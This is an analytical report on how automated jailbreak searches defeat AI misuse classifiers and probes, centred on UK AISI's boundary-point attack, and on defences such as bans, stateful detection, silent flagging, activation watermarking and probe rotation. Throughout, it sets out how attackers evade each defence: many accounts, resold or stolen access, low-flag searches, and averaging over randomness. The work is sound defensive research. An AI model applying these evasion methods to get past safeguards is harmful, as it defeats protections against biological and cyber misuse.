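In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that had defeated two of the strongest safeguards in commercial use. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes the attack, which learned only whether the classifier had flagged each query. It took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 to defeat the classifier that OpenAI used to screen prompts to GPT-5.

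Both attacks produced universal jailbreaks, which worked on biological misuse questions that the institute had not used to develop them. The institute graded answers by the technical details they contained. When its testers asked each question 50 times and kept the best answer, they scored 80.4% against Anthropic's system, with some extra prompting, and 94.3% against OpenAI's. In an earlier test, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one universal jailbreak.

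These query counts are low given how little each verdict reveals. Telling a 50% flag rate from a 52% one takes 20,000 queries, so 660,000 queries would allow only 33 such comparisons. The attack must have used its queries far more efficiently than simple comparisons would.

The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways, which the institute and the accompanying paper set out:

- The institute's accounts were exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many flags would probably have led to a ban, and providers have other ways of catching such a campaign.
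- A jailbreak that people had written dealt with the guarded model's own refusals, so the automated attack had to defeat only the classifier. The institute says jailbreaks for the model are much easier to develop. This also made the verdicts easier to read, because few refusals would have come from the model.
- Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, assume a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same text the same verdict.
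- The $330 and $210 do not include the work of inventing the method, which took months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

For a well-funded group, the only serious obstacle is getting the exemption from bans. The other requirements put the attack beyond most individuals in early 2026, because the institute withheld its code and some details of the method.

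Later tests suggest that the cost of a jailbreak varies greatly between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of four models under identical conditions in July. FAR.AI could reliably get Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank CNAS, credits the UK institute's technique with making jailbreaks easier to find. It cites a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the institute found in six hours, but gives no evidence that the institute found it using accept-or-block answers alone.

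### Whether the result applies to probes

The institute probably did not attack a probe. Davies and colleagues tested the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, and they describe Constitutional Classifiers as based on language models. Anthropic's reported trial of its probe-based system on real traffic to that model began on 1 December. The trial was a shadow deployment, which normally blocks nothing, so the institute would not have seen the probe's verdicts even if the trial had started earlier. OpenAI's classifier read only the prompt, and OpenAI has not described it as a probe.

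Anthropic later ran the attack itself against the classifiers then protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). On 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges (23 to 25 out of 25) got past the latest classifier. Zhu and colleagues describe the target as an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt, and do not mention a probe. The result shows that the attack still worked months later on at least part of Anthropic's safeguards, but not that it would evade a probe.

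The same study suggests that attackers can evade the classifier without ruining the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues gave the jailbroken models harmless science questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and the models lost less than 5% of their normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 2%. Versions of the attack that lowered the classifier's score further did not reduce accuracy any more. Performance fell much more on a preliminary test with long biology tasks, but Zhu and colleagues think an attacker could avoid that by adapting the attack to such tasks.

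A probe may resist this attack better than a separate classifier does. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the attack confuses the classifier, while the guarded model ignores the confusing part and answers the question. This can happen because the two are different models and can react differently to the same text. A probe, however, uses the guarded model's own activations. If that model processes a request well enough to answer it, its activations should contain signs of what the request is about, and a good probe may still detect them.

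That argument is limited because the attack in the published tests targeted separate classifiers, while an attacker targeting a probe would look for texts that the model understands but the probe misclassifies. Such texts exist for at least some probes. Bailey and colleagues found some using scores, and GPT-5, without access to scores, found conversations that Blandfort and Graham's probe missed. An attacker who searches using only accept-or-block answers does not need to know whether the detector is a probe, a language model or a combination.

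In Anthropic's January 2026 system, an attacker would have to deal with both the probe and the classifier, because the system combines their logits, weighting the probe's slightly more heavily. Suppose an attack pushed only the classifier's logit down, to −2. With the cut-off of 0 from the earlier example, the system would still refuse the exchange if the probe's logit was above about 1.6, which indicates fairly high confidence that the exchange is harmful.

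## Rate limits, account bans and delayed responses

An attacker who learns only from verdicts has to send the provider many queries, and the provider can log them all. UK AISI needed about 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's classifiers, using accounts that were exempt from bans. Such a search produces many flags, because the attacker learns most from each verdict when the detector flags about half of all attempts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) found that when existing attacks of this kind were run against image classifiers, 50% to 84% of their queries were flagged.

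The search also produces many similar queries, because the attacker has to compare versions that differ only slightly. *AdvQDet* (2024), which describes a detector for image classifiers, calls this an inherent weakness of query-based attacks.

### Query limits

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries an account can send, but limits that suit ordinary customers barely slow an attacker. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service then allowed 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, one account could send 660,000 queries in about six hours. With a limit of 1,000 a day, one account would need 660 days, but an attacker with 660 accounts could still finish in one day.

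A limit that low would also hinder businesses, which may have good reasons to send far more than 1,000 queries a day. Limiting the number of flags makes more sense, because most users rarely trigger any.

### Bans after repeated flags

Suppose a provider bans an account at its third flag, and an ordinary user sends 200 harmless queries before the count returns to zero. If the detector flags 0.05% of those queries, the rate Anthropic measured on real traffic, the user can expect $\lambda = 200 \times 0.0005 = 0.1$ flags. The chance of three or more is

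$$P \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.015\%$$

Out of ten million such users, about 1,500 would lose their accounts. An attacker who sends 660,000 queries and has half of them flagged would lose 110,000 accounts, each after about six queries. UK AISI's queries cost about $330. If a new account costs a dollar, the bans would add $110,000 to that.

The example assumes that every user has the same flag rate, that flags are independent, and that they expire after 200 queries. If flags lasted for 2,000 queries instead, an ordinary user would get one flag on average over that span and have an 8% chance of a ban.

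Flag rates also differ between people. Biologists and security workers ask legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose that 1% of users are such specialists, with a flag rate of 1%, and that everyone else has a rate of 0.04%, which leaves the overall rate at 0.05%.

| | Ban at 3 flags | Ban at 10 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists banned, out of 100,000 | 32,000 | 5 |
| Other users banned, out of 9.9 million | 800 | 0 |
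| Accounts the attacker loses | 110,000 | 33,000 |

If accounts are banned at the third flag, the number of innocent people banned rises from 1,500 to about 33,000, even though the detector flags no more harmless queries than before. Banning at the tenth flag instead spares nearly all of them, and the attacker still loses 33,000 accounts. However, a specialist whose work drew flags 5% of the time would still have a 54% chance of being banned.

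A provider could exempt specialists after checking who they are, but attackers exploit exemptions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups among the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts.

The right number of flags also depends on the safeguard. In Anthropic's early figures for Claude Fable 5, up to one session in twenty involved a switch to another model. If each switch had counted as a flag, a user with 60 sessions would have had up to a 58% chance of reaching three flags.

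### Counting flags on large accounts

A company that sends a million queries through one account would collect about 500 flags at the ordinary rate, so a simple count would ban every large customer. The provider can look for flags that come close together instead, by keeping a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

Let $x_t$ be +10 when the detector flags query $t$ and −1 when it does not. These values assume that the detector flags half of an attacker's queries and 0.05% of a customer's. A query from the attacker is then 1,000 times as likely to be flagged as one from the customer, and $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. It is about half as likely to go unflagged, and $\log_2 0.5 = -1$.

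If the alarm goes off at a total of 25, triggering it takes three flags with no more than five unflagged queries between them. The attacker would usually trigger it at the third flag. The company would have about a 0.3% chance of triggering it in a million queries, if the flags on its queries are independent. An attacker could keep the total down by sending harmless queries between the flagged ones, so the provider would also need to watch each account's flag rate over a longer period.

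Keeping a running total of suspicion scores is mathematically sound only if the scores tend to rise once an attack begins and do not rise on harmless traffic. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that added up suspicion over the turns of a conversation, using 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15% of those that did not. The second group may have included failed attacks, but a monitor that raises an alarm less often when an attack succeeds is no help.

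### Attacks that cause fewer flags

Attackers can redesign a search to cause fewer flags. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers should measure an attack by

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \times c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \times c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flag. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged queries for every flagged one.

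Their redesigned attacks cut the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the median number of flags fell from 172 to 79, while total queries rose from 225 to 311. If the service suspended each account after seven flags, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

The sevenfold reduction in flagged queries required about 350 times as many unflagged queries, but another version of the same attack cut flagged queries fourfold with less than five times as many unflagged ones. Nobody has shown that an attack on a language model could do the same, but if one could, it would need about 27,000 accounts instead of 110,000, and its queries would cost about $800.

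According to Davies and colleagues, Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that probe-based classifiers may resist UK AISI's attack better than text-based ones. If they do, an attack on a probe would take more queries and get more accounts banned than an attack on a text-based classifier.

Bans do little against attackers who develop their attacks elsewhere. The transferred attack that McKenzie and colleagues tested needed at most 40 attempts per request, so under a rule that bans an account after three flags, an attacker would lose at most about 13 accounts per request.

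### Comparing queries with earlier ones

A provider can also detect a search by the similarity of its queries, even if none of them looks harmful. In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed the first such detector for attacks on classifiers. They called it stateful because it stores earlier queries instead of assessing each one alone.

Their detector passes each image through an encoder, a neural network that turns it into 256 numbers. They trained the encoder to give nearly the same numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it. The detector then measures the average distance from the new query $x$ to the $k$ most similar earlier queries from the same account:

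$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert$$

Here $E(x)$ is the encoder's output. With $k = 50$, the system closes the account if $d(x)$ falls below a threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Storing the 256 numbers instead of the image saves space and reduces the risk to users' privacy. Chen and colleagues kept the encoder secret, much as a provider keeps a probe's weights secret, so that attackers could not check for themselves which queries would look alike.

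Attacks still succeeded, but they needed many accounts. The best adapted attack, which disguised its queries to look less alike, needed 97. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later defeated the same detector with far fewer accounts (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023).

| Attack | Feedback | Average queries | Accounts | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Labels | 325,200 | 6,377 | Chen and colleagues |
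| Boundary Attack | Labels | 14,720 | 288 | Chen and colleagues |
| NES with disguised queries | Labels | 13,400 | 97 | Chen and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,063 | 21 | Feng and colleagues |
| NES | Scores | 861 | 18 | Feng and colleagues |

An account lasted about 50 queries in both studies, except in the attack with disguised queries. The newer results came from attacks that needed fewer queries, not from better hiding. A provider that relies on bans therefore loses protection whenever somebody invents a more efficient search.

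The two NES results also suggest how much more effective bans are when scores are hidden. NES, the method that Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used in 2018, used up 6,377 accounts with only labels and 18 with scores. Both studies aimed it at a chosen wrong label on the same collection of small images, but their setups differed in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

An attacker can also spread queries across many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the 2019 detector for this weakness. Blacklight's detector compares each query with those from every account and rejects similar ones without banning anyone.

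Feng and colleagues found that attackers could learn from those rejections how different their queries had to be. Their adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against recent stateful defences, up from almost 0%, and cost an extra $1 to $18. When they made *Blacklight* stricter, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses the trade-off between detection and false positives mathematically and derives upper limits on detection rates.

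Most of this evidence concerns images. In a preliminary test on film reviews, Feng and colleagues found that *Blacklight* cut the success rate of an attack on a text classifier from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time. Similarity checks on text therefore seem to work much less well when attackers expect them.

### Linking accounts and reviewing traffic in batches

Accounts under the same control often have more in common than similar queries. In February 2026 Anthropic described three campaigns by Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers. Together, the campaigns involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic linked accounts by their IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. In one campaign, the accounts sent synchronized traffic. A single prompt could look innocent, but variations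 of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

UK AISI recommends this kind of review to counter its own attack. It advises providers to monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may not be enough. Davies and colleagues add that providers should combine immediate checks with later analysis and several sources of data, and design the system assuming that some checks will fail. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against the attack.

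The earlier example shows why batches help. Ten million users who each send 200 queries would produce about a million flags at the 0.05% rate. An attack that added 330,000 flags would raise the total by a third, however many accounts it used. The provider would then have to find what the extra flags had in common, which should be easier if they came from a search that keeps reusing the same text than if they were unrelated mistakes.

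Providers may be able to link requests by their text alone. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and send them from different accounts. Their system stores all traffic without account data. One encoder, trained on about 6,900 harmful goals, places questions that serve the same goal close together. A second encoder, not trained for this task, helps the system avoid treating harmless questions on a related subject as part of an attack.

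The system detected more than 76% of harmful goals it had not seen in training, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Simulated attacks that adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time, but Sun and colleagues did not test attackers searching for a jailbreak. A false positive rate of 0.2% could mean 20,000 false alarms in ten million requests. A provider could use such alarms to choose what to review, but not to ban people automatically.

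### Buying and stealing accounts

The account totals above would deter most individuals, but an attacker doesn't have to open the accounts personally. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as they were banned. The network mixed traffic from the campaigns with other customers' requests. At three flags per account, 20,000 accounts would allow 60,000 flags, less than a fifth of what UK AISI's attack would need in the example. The network could still support the attack if it replaced banned accounts quickly enough or if the attack caused far fewer flags.

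The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account, far more than the six an attacker would get under the three-flag rule. Their prompts were not requests for help with weapons or hacking, so misuse classifiers were unlikely to flag them. The figures show that attackers can get many accounts, but not that those accounts would stay open after repeated flags.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes resellers who get cheap access by registering accounts in bulk, dividing subscriptions between dozens of users and buying accounts with stolen card details. Willison (2026), a software developer, summarises an investigation in which Matt Lenhard found that resellers also abuse free trials and route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots. The resellers' software spreads requests over a pool of accounts,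 so a customer's queries may be scattered without any effort by the customer.

Criminals also take over genuine accounts. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports one victim who was billed $25,000 and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. A $330 search could go unnoticed on an account of that size, and a ban would fall on the victim.

Providers have responded by checking identities. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that some new customers would have to show a government identity document and take a live selfie. Tom's Hardware reports that resellers already recruit people in poorer countries to pass these checks. The checks still raise the price of an account, which matters when an attack needs thousands of accounts.

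Resold access also has a drawback for attackers, who may be testing prompts against the wrong model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that German researchers audited 17 resellers and found that many supplied a different model from the one they advertised.

Providers already ban accounts in large numbers. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, an article on a website for programmers, cites Anthropic's figure of 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025. That is nearly 8,000 a day for all kinds of violations, so 110,000 accounts would be about two weeks of bans. The article also mentions a company whose entire staff lost access to Claude, and a developer whose suspension Anthropic reversed after public attention. Mistakes that can affect a whole company are a reason to have a person review bans, which takes time.

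### Delaying a ban

A provider can block a harmful exchange at once and close the account later. The attacker still sees every verdict but learns less about what led to the ban. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the timing of a ban could reveal about their secret encoder. A careful attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each account if the system closed accounts immediately. Waiting until an account's query count reached the next power of two would reduce this to at most 4.4 bits, because the system could then close an account that sends up to about a million queries at only 21 points.

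The delay gives each account up to twice as many queries, so an attack might need only half as many accounts. Chen and colleagues also considered closing accounts at more closely spaced points, each 10% further on than the last. This would give attackers at most 10% more queries, but the timing of a closure could reveal up to 6.7 bits of information.

A delay measured in hours can weaken bans much more. If a provider closed accounts at the end of each day and an attacker could send 1,000 queries from each one before then, the attacker would need only 660 accounts for the whole search, instead of 110,000. A provider that wants time to review a ban could suspend the account during the review, or sharply limit its queries after the first few flags.

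### Hiding the verdict

To hide the verdict on each query, the provider has to do more than delay the ban. It has to flag the exchange silently, let the answer through and act later. An attacker then can't tell which attempts the probe caught, so they can't run a search that relies on verdicts. However, the attacker may already have the harmful answer by the time the provider acts. Feng and colleagues point out a similar problem with returning random labels to confuse attackers of image classifiers, since a random label may be the mistake the attacker wanted.

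Take a probe that catches 92% of harmful exchanges and a provider that bans at the third flag. On average, an attacker sends $3/0.92 \approx 3.26$ harmful requests before the ban. If the provider blocks flagged exchanges at once, only the 0.26 that the probe misses get through. If it flags them silently, all 3.26 do, which is more than twelve times as many. If a reviewer then takes a day to confirm the ban and the attacker sends 50 more requests in that time, those get through as well. (The example assumes that the guarded model answers everything.)

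Silent flagging also lets an attacker succeed without evading the probe. They only have to get the answers before the account is banned, and someone using resold accounts may not care about losing one.

Claude Fable 5's apps openly route flagged requests to a weaker model. This reveals the verdict to the attacker, but a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer. A provider could also switch models without telling the user, so the attacker would have to guess from the answer's quality or speed which model had written it. If half the queries were flagged and the guesses were right 80% of the time, each answer would give the attacker $1 - H(0.2) \approx 0.28$ bits about the verdict instead of 1. The attacker would need at least 3.6 times as many queries to learn the same amount, and would have more accounts banned as a result.

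| Response to a flag | What the attacker learns | What harmful output gets out | Effect on a harmless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate block and prompt ban | Every verdict | Answers the probe misses | Loses the answer, and sometimes the account |
| Immediate block, delayed ban | Every verdict, but less about the rule for bans | Answers the probe misses, over a longer period | Loses the answer, but a reviewer may prevent the ban |
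| Open switch to a weaker model | Every verdict | Whatever the weaker model provides | Gets a weaker answer and knows why |
| Hidden switch to a weaker model | A guess at each verdict | Whatever the weaker model provides | Gets a weaker answer without knowing why |
| Silent flag, later ban | Very little before the ban | Full answers until the ban | Notices nothing unless banned |

The best choice depends on how much damage one answer can do. If a single detailed answer about a biological weapon could be enough to cause serious harm, the provider should block it at once, even though the attacker learns that it was flagged. Silent flagging makes more sense when harm builds up over many requests, as in a long hacking operation, because the provider can step in before the operation is finished. It also suits exchanges that score just below the threshold for a block. The provider would let these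 through anyway, so recording them reveals nothing extra to the attacker and helps the provider notice early when someone is searching for a way past the probe.

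## Secret keys, randomness and replacing the probe

Bans and query limits do little against an attacker who develops an attack on a substitute probe and sends the provider only the finished attack. The hidden probe can stop this attacker only if it differs from anything an outsider could train. Ordinary training makes this difficult, because a probe's weights describe a difference between harmful and harmless activations that already exists in the guarded model.

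In activation watermarking, introduced in March 2026, the provider first picks a direction at random, then trains the model so that its activations point that way when it writes something harmful. This direction is much closer to a true secret key than an ordinary probe's weights are, because it contains no information about the training data and everything else about the method can be public.

### How activation watermarking works

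The provider first seeds a random number generator with a key $k$ to produce a list of numbers $w_k$, as long as an activation at the layer it plans to read. In Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the tests, the list has 3,584 numbers. An attacker who drew another list at random would usually get a cosine similarity of about 0.017 with the secret one, and the chance of exceeding 0.1 is roughly one in a billion.

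At this stage the direction is useless for detection, because harmful and harmless answers are equally unrelated to it. The provider therefore fine-tunes the model on examples of both. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise, has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}$$

The first part compares the model's predictions with those of a frozen copy of the original and grows as they drift apart, which protects the model's ordinary abilities. The second part is the watermark. It falls when the activations of a harmful answer move towards $w_k$, and rises when those of a harmless answer do. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine similarity between an answer's activations and $w_k$, the simplest term with this effect is

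$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}} = -y\,\bar c, \qquad y = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{for a harmful answer} \\ -1 & \text{for a harmless answer} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the watermark counts in the loss. With $\lambda = 5$, the value that worked best, raising $\bar c$ from 0.02 to 0.30 on a harmful answer lowers the second part of the loss by $5 \times 0.28 = 1.4$. That change reduces the total loss as long as it adds less than 1.4 to the first part.

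Harmful answers often begin with harmless text, so a separate safety model marks the first unsafe token and training ignores everything before it. The method worked better when each token's weight rose from zero at the first unsafe token to one at the last.

Once the model is in use, the provider averages the cosine similarity over the $n$ tokens of each answer:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{w_k \cdot h_t}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

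The provider flags the answer if $T_k$ exceeds a threshold, which it sets so that 1% of harmless answers score higher. For example, a four-token answer with similarities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.42 has $T_k = 0.20$, so the provider would flag it if the threshold were 0.08.

This calculation is almost the same as an ordinary linear probe's and takes about as little compute. The weights are hard to guess because they come from a random draw rather than from the data.

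### Results against ordinary attacks

The developers compared the watermark with an ordinary probe and with two guard models (separate language models that classify text), Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. They used four types of jailbreak, none of them aimed at a detector. The table shows the chance that each detector ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Type of attack | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
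|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 72% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| Fictional framing | 82% | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Translation | 44% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 41% | 79% | 87% | 90% |

The differences between the ordinary probe and the watermark are small, and a detector that ranks answers well still misses many harmful ones at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the watermark missed a smaller share of harmful answers than every other detector on three of the four types of attack. It missed 34% of harmful answers from translated requests. On AutoDAN it missed 68%, compared with 75% for the ordinary probe. On ready-made templates, the ordinary probe missed 33% and the watermark 46%. The watermark is therefore at best a modest improvement against attackers who know nothing about the detector.

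Unlike an ordinary probe, it also changes the guarded model. Averaged over ten random keys, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 2.2 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Companies compete over differences of about two points, and the loss would affect every customer.

### Results when the attacker lacks the key

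The watermark is mainly meant to resist attackers who build a substitute detector. Its developers changed AutoDAN so that it also rewarded attempts that evaded a detector, then gave it a substitute for the real one. The substitute was a second, independently trained probe when the target was the ordinary probe, and a detector with a different key when the target was the watermark.

The ordinary probe missed 93% of the resulting harmful answers, and the two guard models missed 79% and 85%. The watermark missed an average of 37% across pairs of keys, with a range of 24% to 59%. Evasion therefore fell sharply when the attacker had the wrong key.

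The gap between 93% and 37% overstates the benefit. AutoDAN got 68% of its harmful answers past the watermark when it did not target a detector, so targeting the wrong key made the attack worse. The developers' explanation is that evasion of one random key does not carry over to another. That explains why targeting the wrong key did not help, but not why evasion fell from 68% to 37%. An attacker can choose whichever version works better, and on these figures would get 93% of harmful answers past the ordinary probe and 68% past the watermark. The watermark would therefore reduce evasion by about a quarter instead of more than half.

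An attacker could also prepare against many keys at once. The developers searched 1,000 candidate attacks for ones that produced harmful answers and evaded four detectors with different keys. Only 16 did, and six of those (37.5%) also evaded a fifth detector. That is almost exactly the rate for attacks prepared against one key, so preparing against four brought no visible benefit, but with only 16 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%. The developers also report the result as six successes in 1,000, or 0.6%, which makes the attack look weaker than it is because the attacker can discard the other 984 candidates on their own computer and send the provider only the 16.

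### Why a random key does not make evasion impossible

An attacker can evade the watermark without discovering the key. The developers think most of the remaining evasion comes from harmful answers that barely activate the watermark, whatever the key is. The model has to learn from examples which answers count as harmful. When it has not learned that an answer is harmful, its activations do not move towards $w_k$, and keeping $w_k$ secret does not help. A cipher does not have this weakness because it scrambles every message.

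The developers offer no proof of security. Three of their four types of attack used fixed templates or translation and did not adjust to the model's replies. They also assumed that attackers cannot query the real detector, and they make no claim about attackers who can. Someone who sees verdicts from the provider's API can search for answers that evade detection under the actual key, as they could with an ordinary probe, and the remaining gaps would make that search easier.

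The watermark also requires the provider to keep the fine-tuned model private. Anyone with both this model and the public original could run harmful text through each and compare the activations. The average difference would probably point close to $w_k$, because fine-tuning moved the activations in that direction. A company can keep the fine-tuned model private if it hosts its own copy of Qwen, but not if it releases the weights of its own model.

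Random directions also have a use that learned ones lack. They are nearly unrelated to one another, so a provider can assign one to each policy and see which policy an answer broke. In a test with 20 invented people, each with a secret that the model had memorised, the direction with the strongest signal identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. However, the secrets were short strings, which are easier to mark than dangerous advice that can take many forms.

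### Replacing the probe on a schedule

A provider that does not want to alter its model could instead replace its probe every week or month. This works only if attacks on the old probe fail against the new one.

Attacks that beat a linear probe will almost certainly still work after the probe is retrained on the same data. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect AI agents that secretly encode sensitive data, such as passwords, in their output. Probes trained from different random seeds had cosine similarities above 0.998. By the formula for two linear probes, an attacker who had to lower the old probe's score by 4 to get past it would have to lower that same score by 4.01 to get past the new probe.

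Different training data changes a linear probe much more. Revankar and colleagues also calculated a separate direction for each of nine ways of encoding data, and these had cosine similarities of only 0.32 to 0.64. But a probe trained on eight of the encodings recognised the ninth almost perfectly in most of the models they tested, so different directions can still detect much the same thing. Inputs that evade one probe may therefore also evade another trained on different data.

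Probes built from small neural networks vary more from one random initialization to the next, so Kramár and colleagues trained many and kept the best. This variation gives a provider different probes to rotate through, but if it deploys the best one first, every replacement will be worse by the measure the provider used to choose it.

The timing matters as well. Suppose an attacker needs ten days to develop an attack that always evades the current probe, and uses the previous attack in the meantime. If the provider replaces the probe every $L$ days and a share $q$ of old attacks still work on the new one, the average share of the attacker's harmful answers that go unflagged is

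$$\frac{(L - 10) + 10q}{L}$$

The 93% in the table below comes from the test above in which attacks on one ordinary probe also evaded a second one that the researchers had trained independently. The 40% is an invented figure for a very different replacement probe.

| Days between replacements | Similar probe ($q = 0.93$) | Very different probe ($q = 0.40$) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99% | 93% |
| 30 | 98% | 80% |
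| 10 | 93% | 40% |

Replacing the probe achieves little unless the provider does it often and each new probe differs from the last. Real searches may take much less than ten days if the provider allows many queries a minute.

Replacing the probe can even help a patient attacker. If each monthly probe misses 8% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, a request blocked in January has a 60% chance of getting past at least one of that year's remaining eleven probes. The attacker only has to resend it once a month, which is too rarely to trigger most ban rules.

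### Choosing among several probes at random

A provider can also train several probes and pick one at random for each request, so the attacker doesn't know which probe will check it. This helps less if the probes make the same mistakes.

Suppose that an attack has an 80% chance of evading any one of five probes, and that the attacker has to get past all five. This might happen in a hacking operation that takes five requests, each of which meets a different probe. If the probes err independently, the chance of success is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. If they all miss the same inputs, it is still 0.8. For cases in between, let $s$ be the share of attacks on which the five probes always agree, and suppose that they err independently on the rest:

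$$P(\text{evade all five}) = 0.8\,s + 0.33\,(1 - s)$$

| Share of attacks on which the probes agree | Chance of evading all five |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

Drawing the probe at random doesn't change the odds for someone who needs only one harmful answer, because the chance of evading the drawn probe is 80% in every row.

The tests on several watermark keys are the best available evidence on whether detectors with different keys err independently. If they do, an attack that has evaded four should be no more likely than any other to evade the fifth, and the 37.5% result fits that. But the developers' own explanation is that some answers barely activate the watermark under any key, in which case an attack that has evaded four should be more likely to evade the fifth. The experiment was too small to show which is right, since the true rate could be as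 high as 61%. The outlook is worse for ordinary probes, because Bailey and colleagues found that evasion often carries over even between different types of detector.

Independence may be easier to get by combining different kinds of detector, as Anthropic's system does. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe and a small separate classifier together let fewer attacks through than a group of separate classifiers alone, even though the group used more compute.

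A provider with five good probes has little reason to use only one at a time, because probes add so little computation that it can run all five on every exchange and flag anything that any of them flags. An attacker would then need to evade all five to get even a single answer. However, running all five produces more false positives. Five independent probes that each flag 1% of harmless exchanges would together flag 4.9%. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the provider would have to set each probe's threshold to flag about 0.2%, and each would then miss more harm. Choosing one probe at random avoids this problem but gives the attacker a useful new source of information.

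### How attackers average over randomness

An attacker learns nothing more by repeating a query if the detector always gives the same verdict on the same text. But if the provider picks one of the five probes at random for each query, a text that three of them flag is blocked about 60% of the time, and an attacker who sends it repeatedly can estimate that share. This gives the attacker a rough score for the text, and the provider hides scores to slow down an attacker's search.

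An attacker does not need many repetitions. A text that all five probes flag is always blocked, while one that four of them flag gets through one time in five and would be blocked 14 times in a row only 4% of the time. After 14 straight blocks, the attacker can therefore be fairly confident that all five probes flag the text. Distinguishing a text that three probes flag from one that two flag takes about 94 queries for each text, by the same formula used to compare two variants of an attack.

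Researchers on image classifiers learned in 2018 that randomness offers less protection than it seems to. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each image by a random amount and adding a random border before classifying it. Its strongest test used attacks prepared against 21 fixed combinations of size and border, and one classifier still recognised 32.8% of the attacked images. The paper dismissed preparing attacks against a wider range of random choices as computationally impossible.

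Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, still defeated the defence by looking for changes to an image that worked on average over its random choices, rather than for a single choice. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, averaging over ten random draws at each step was enough. The randomness made each step about ten times as much work but did not make the attack less likely to succeed.

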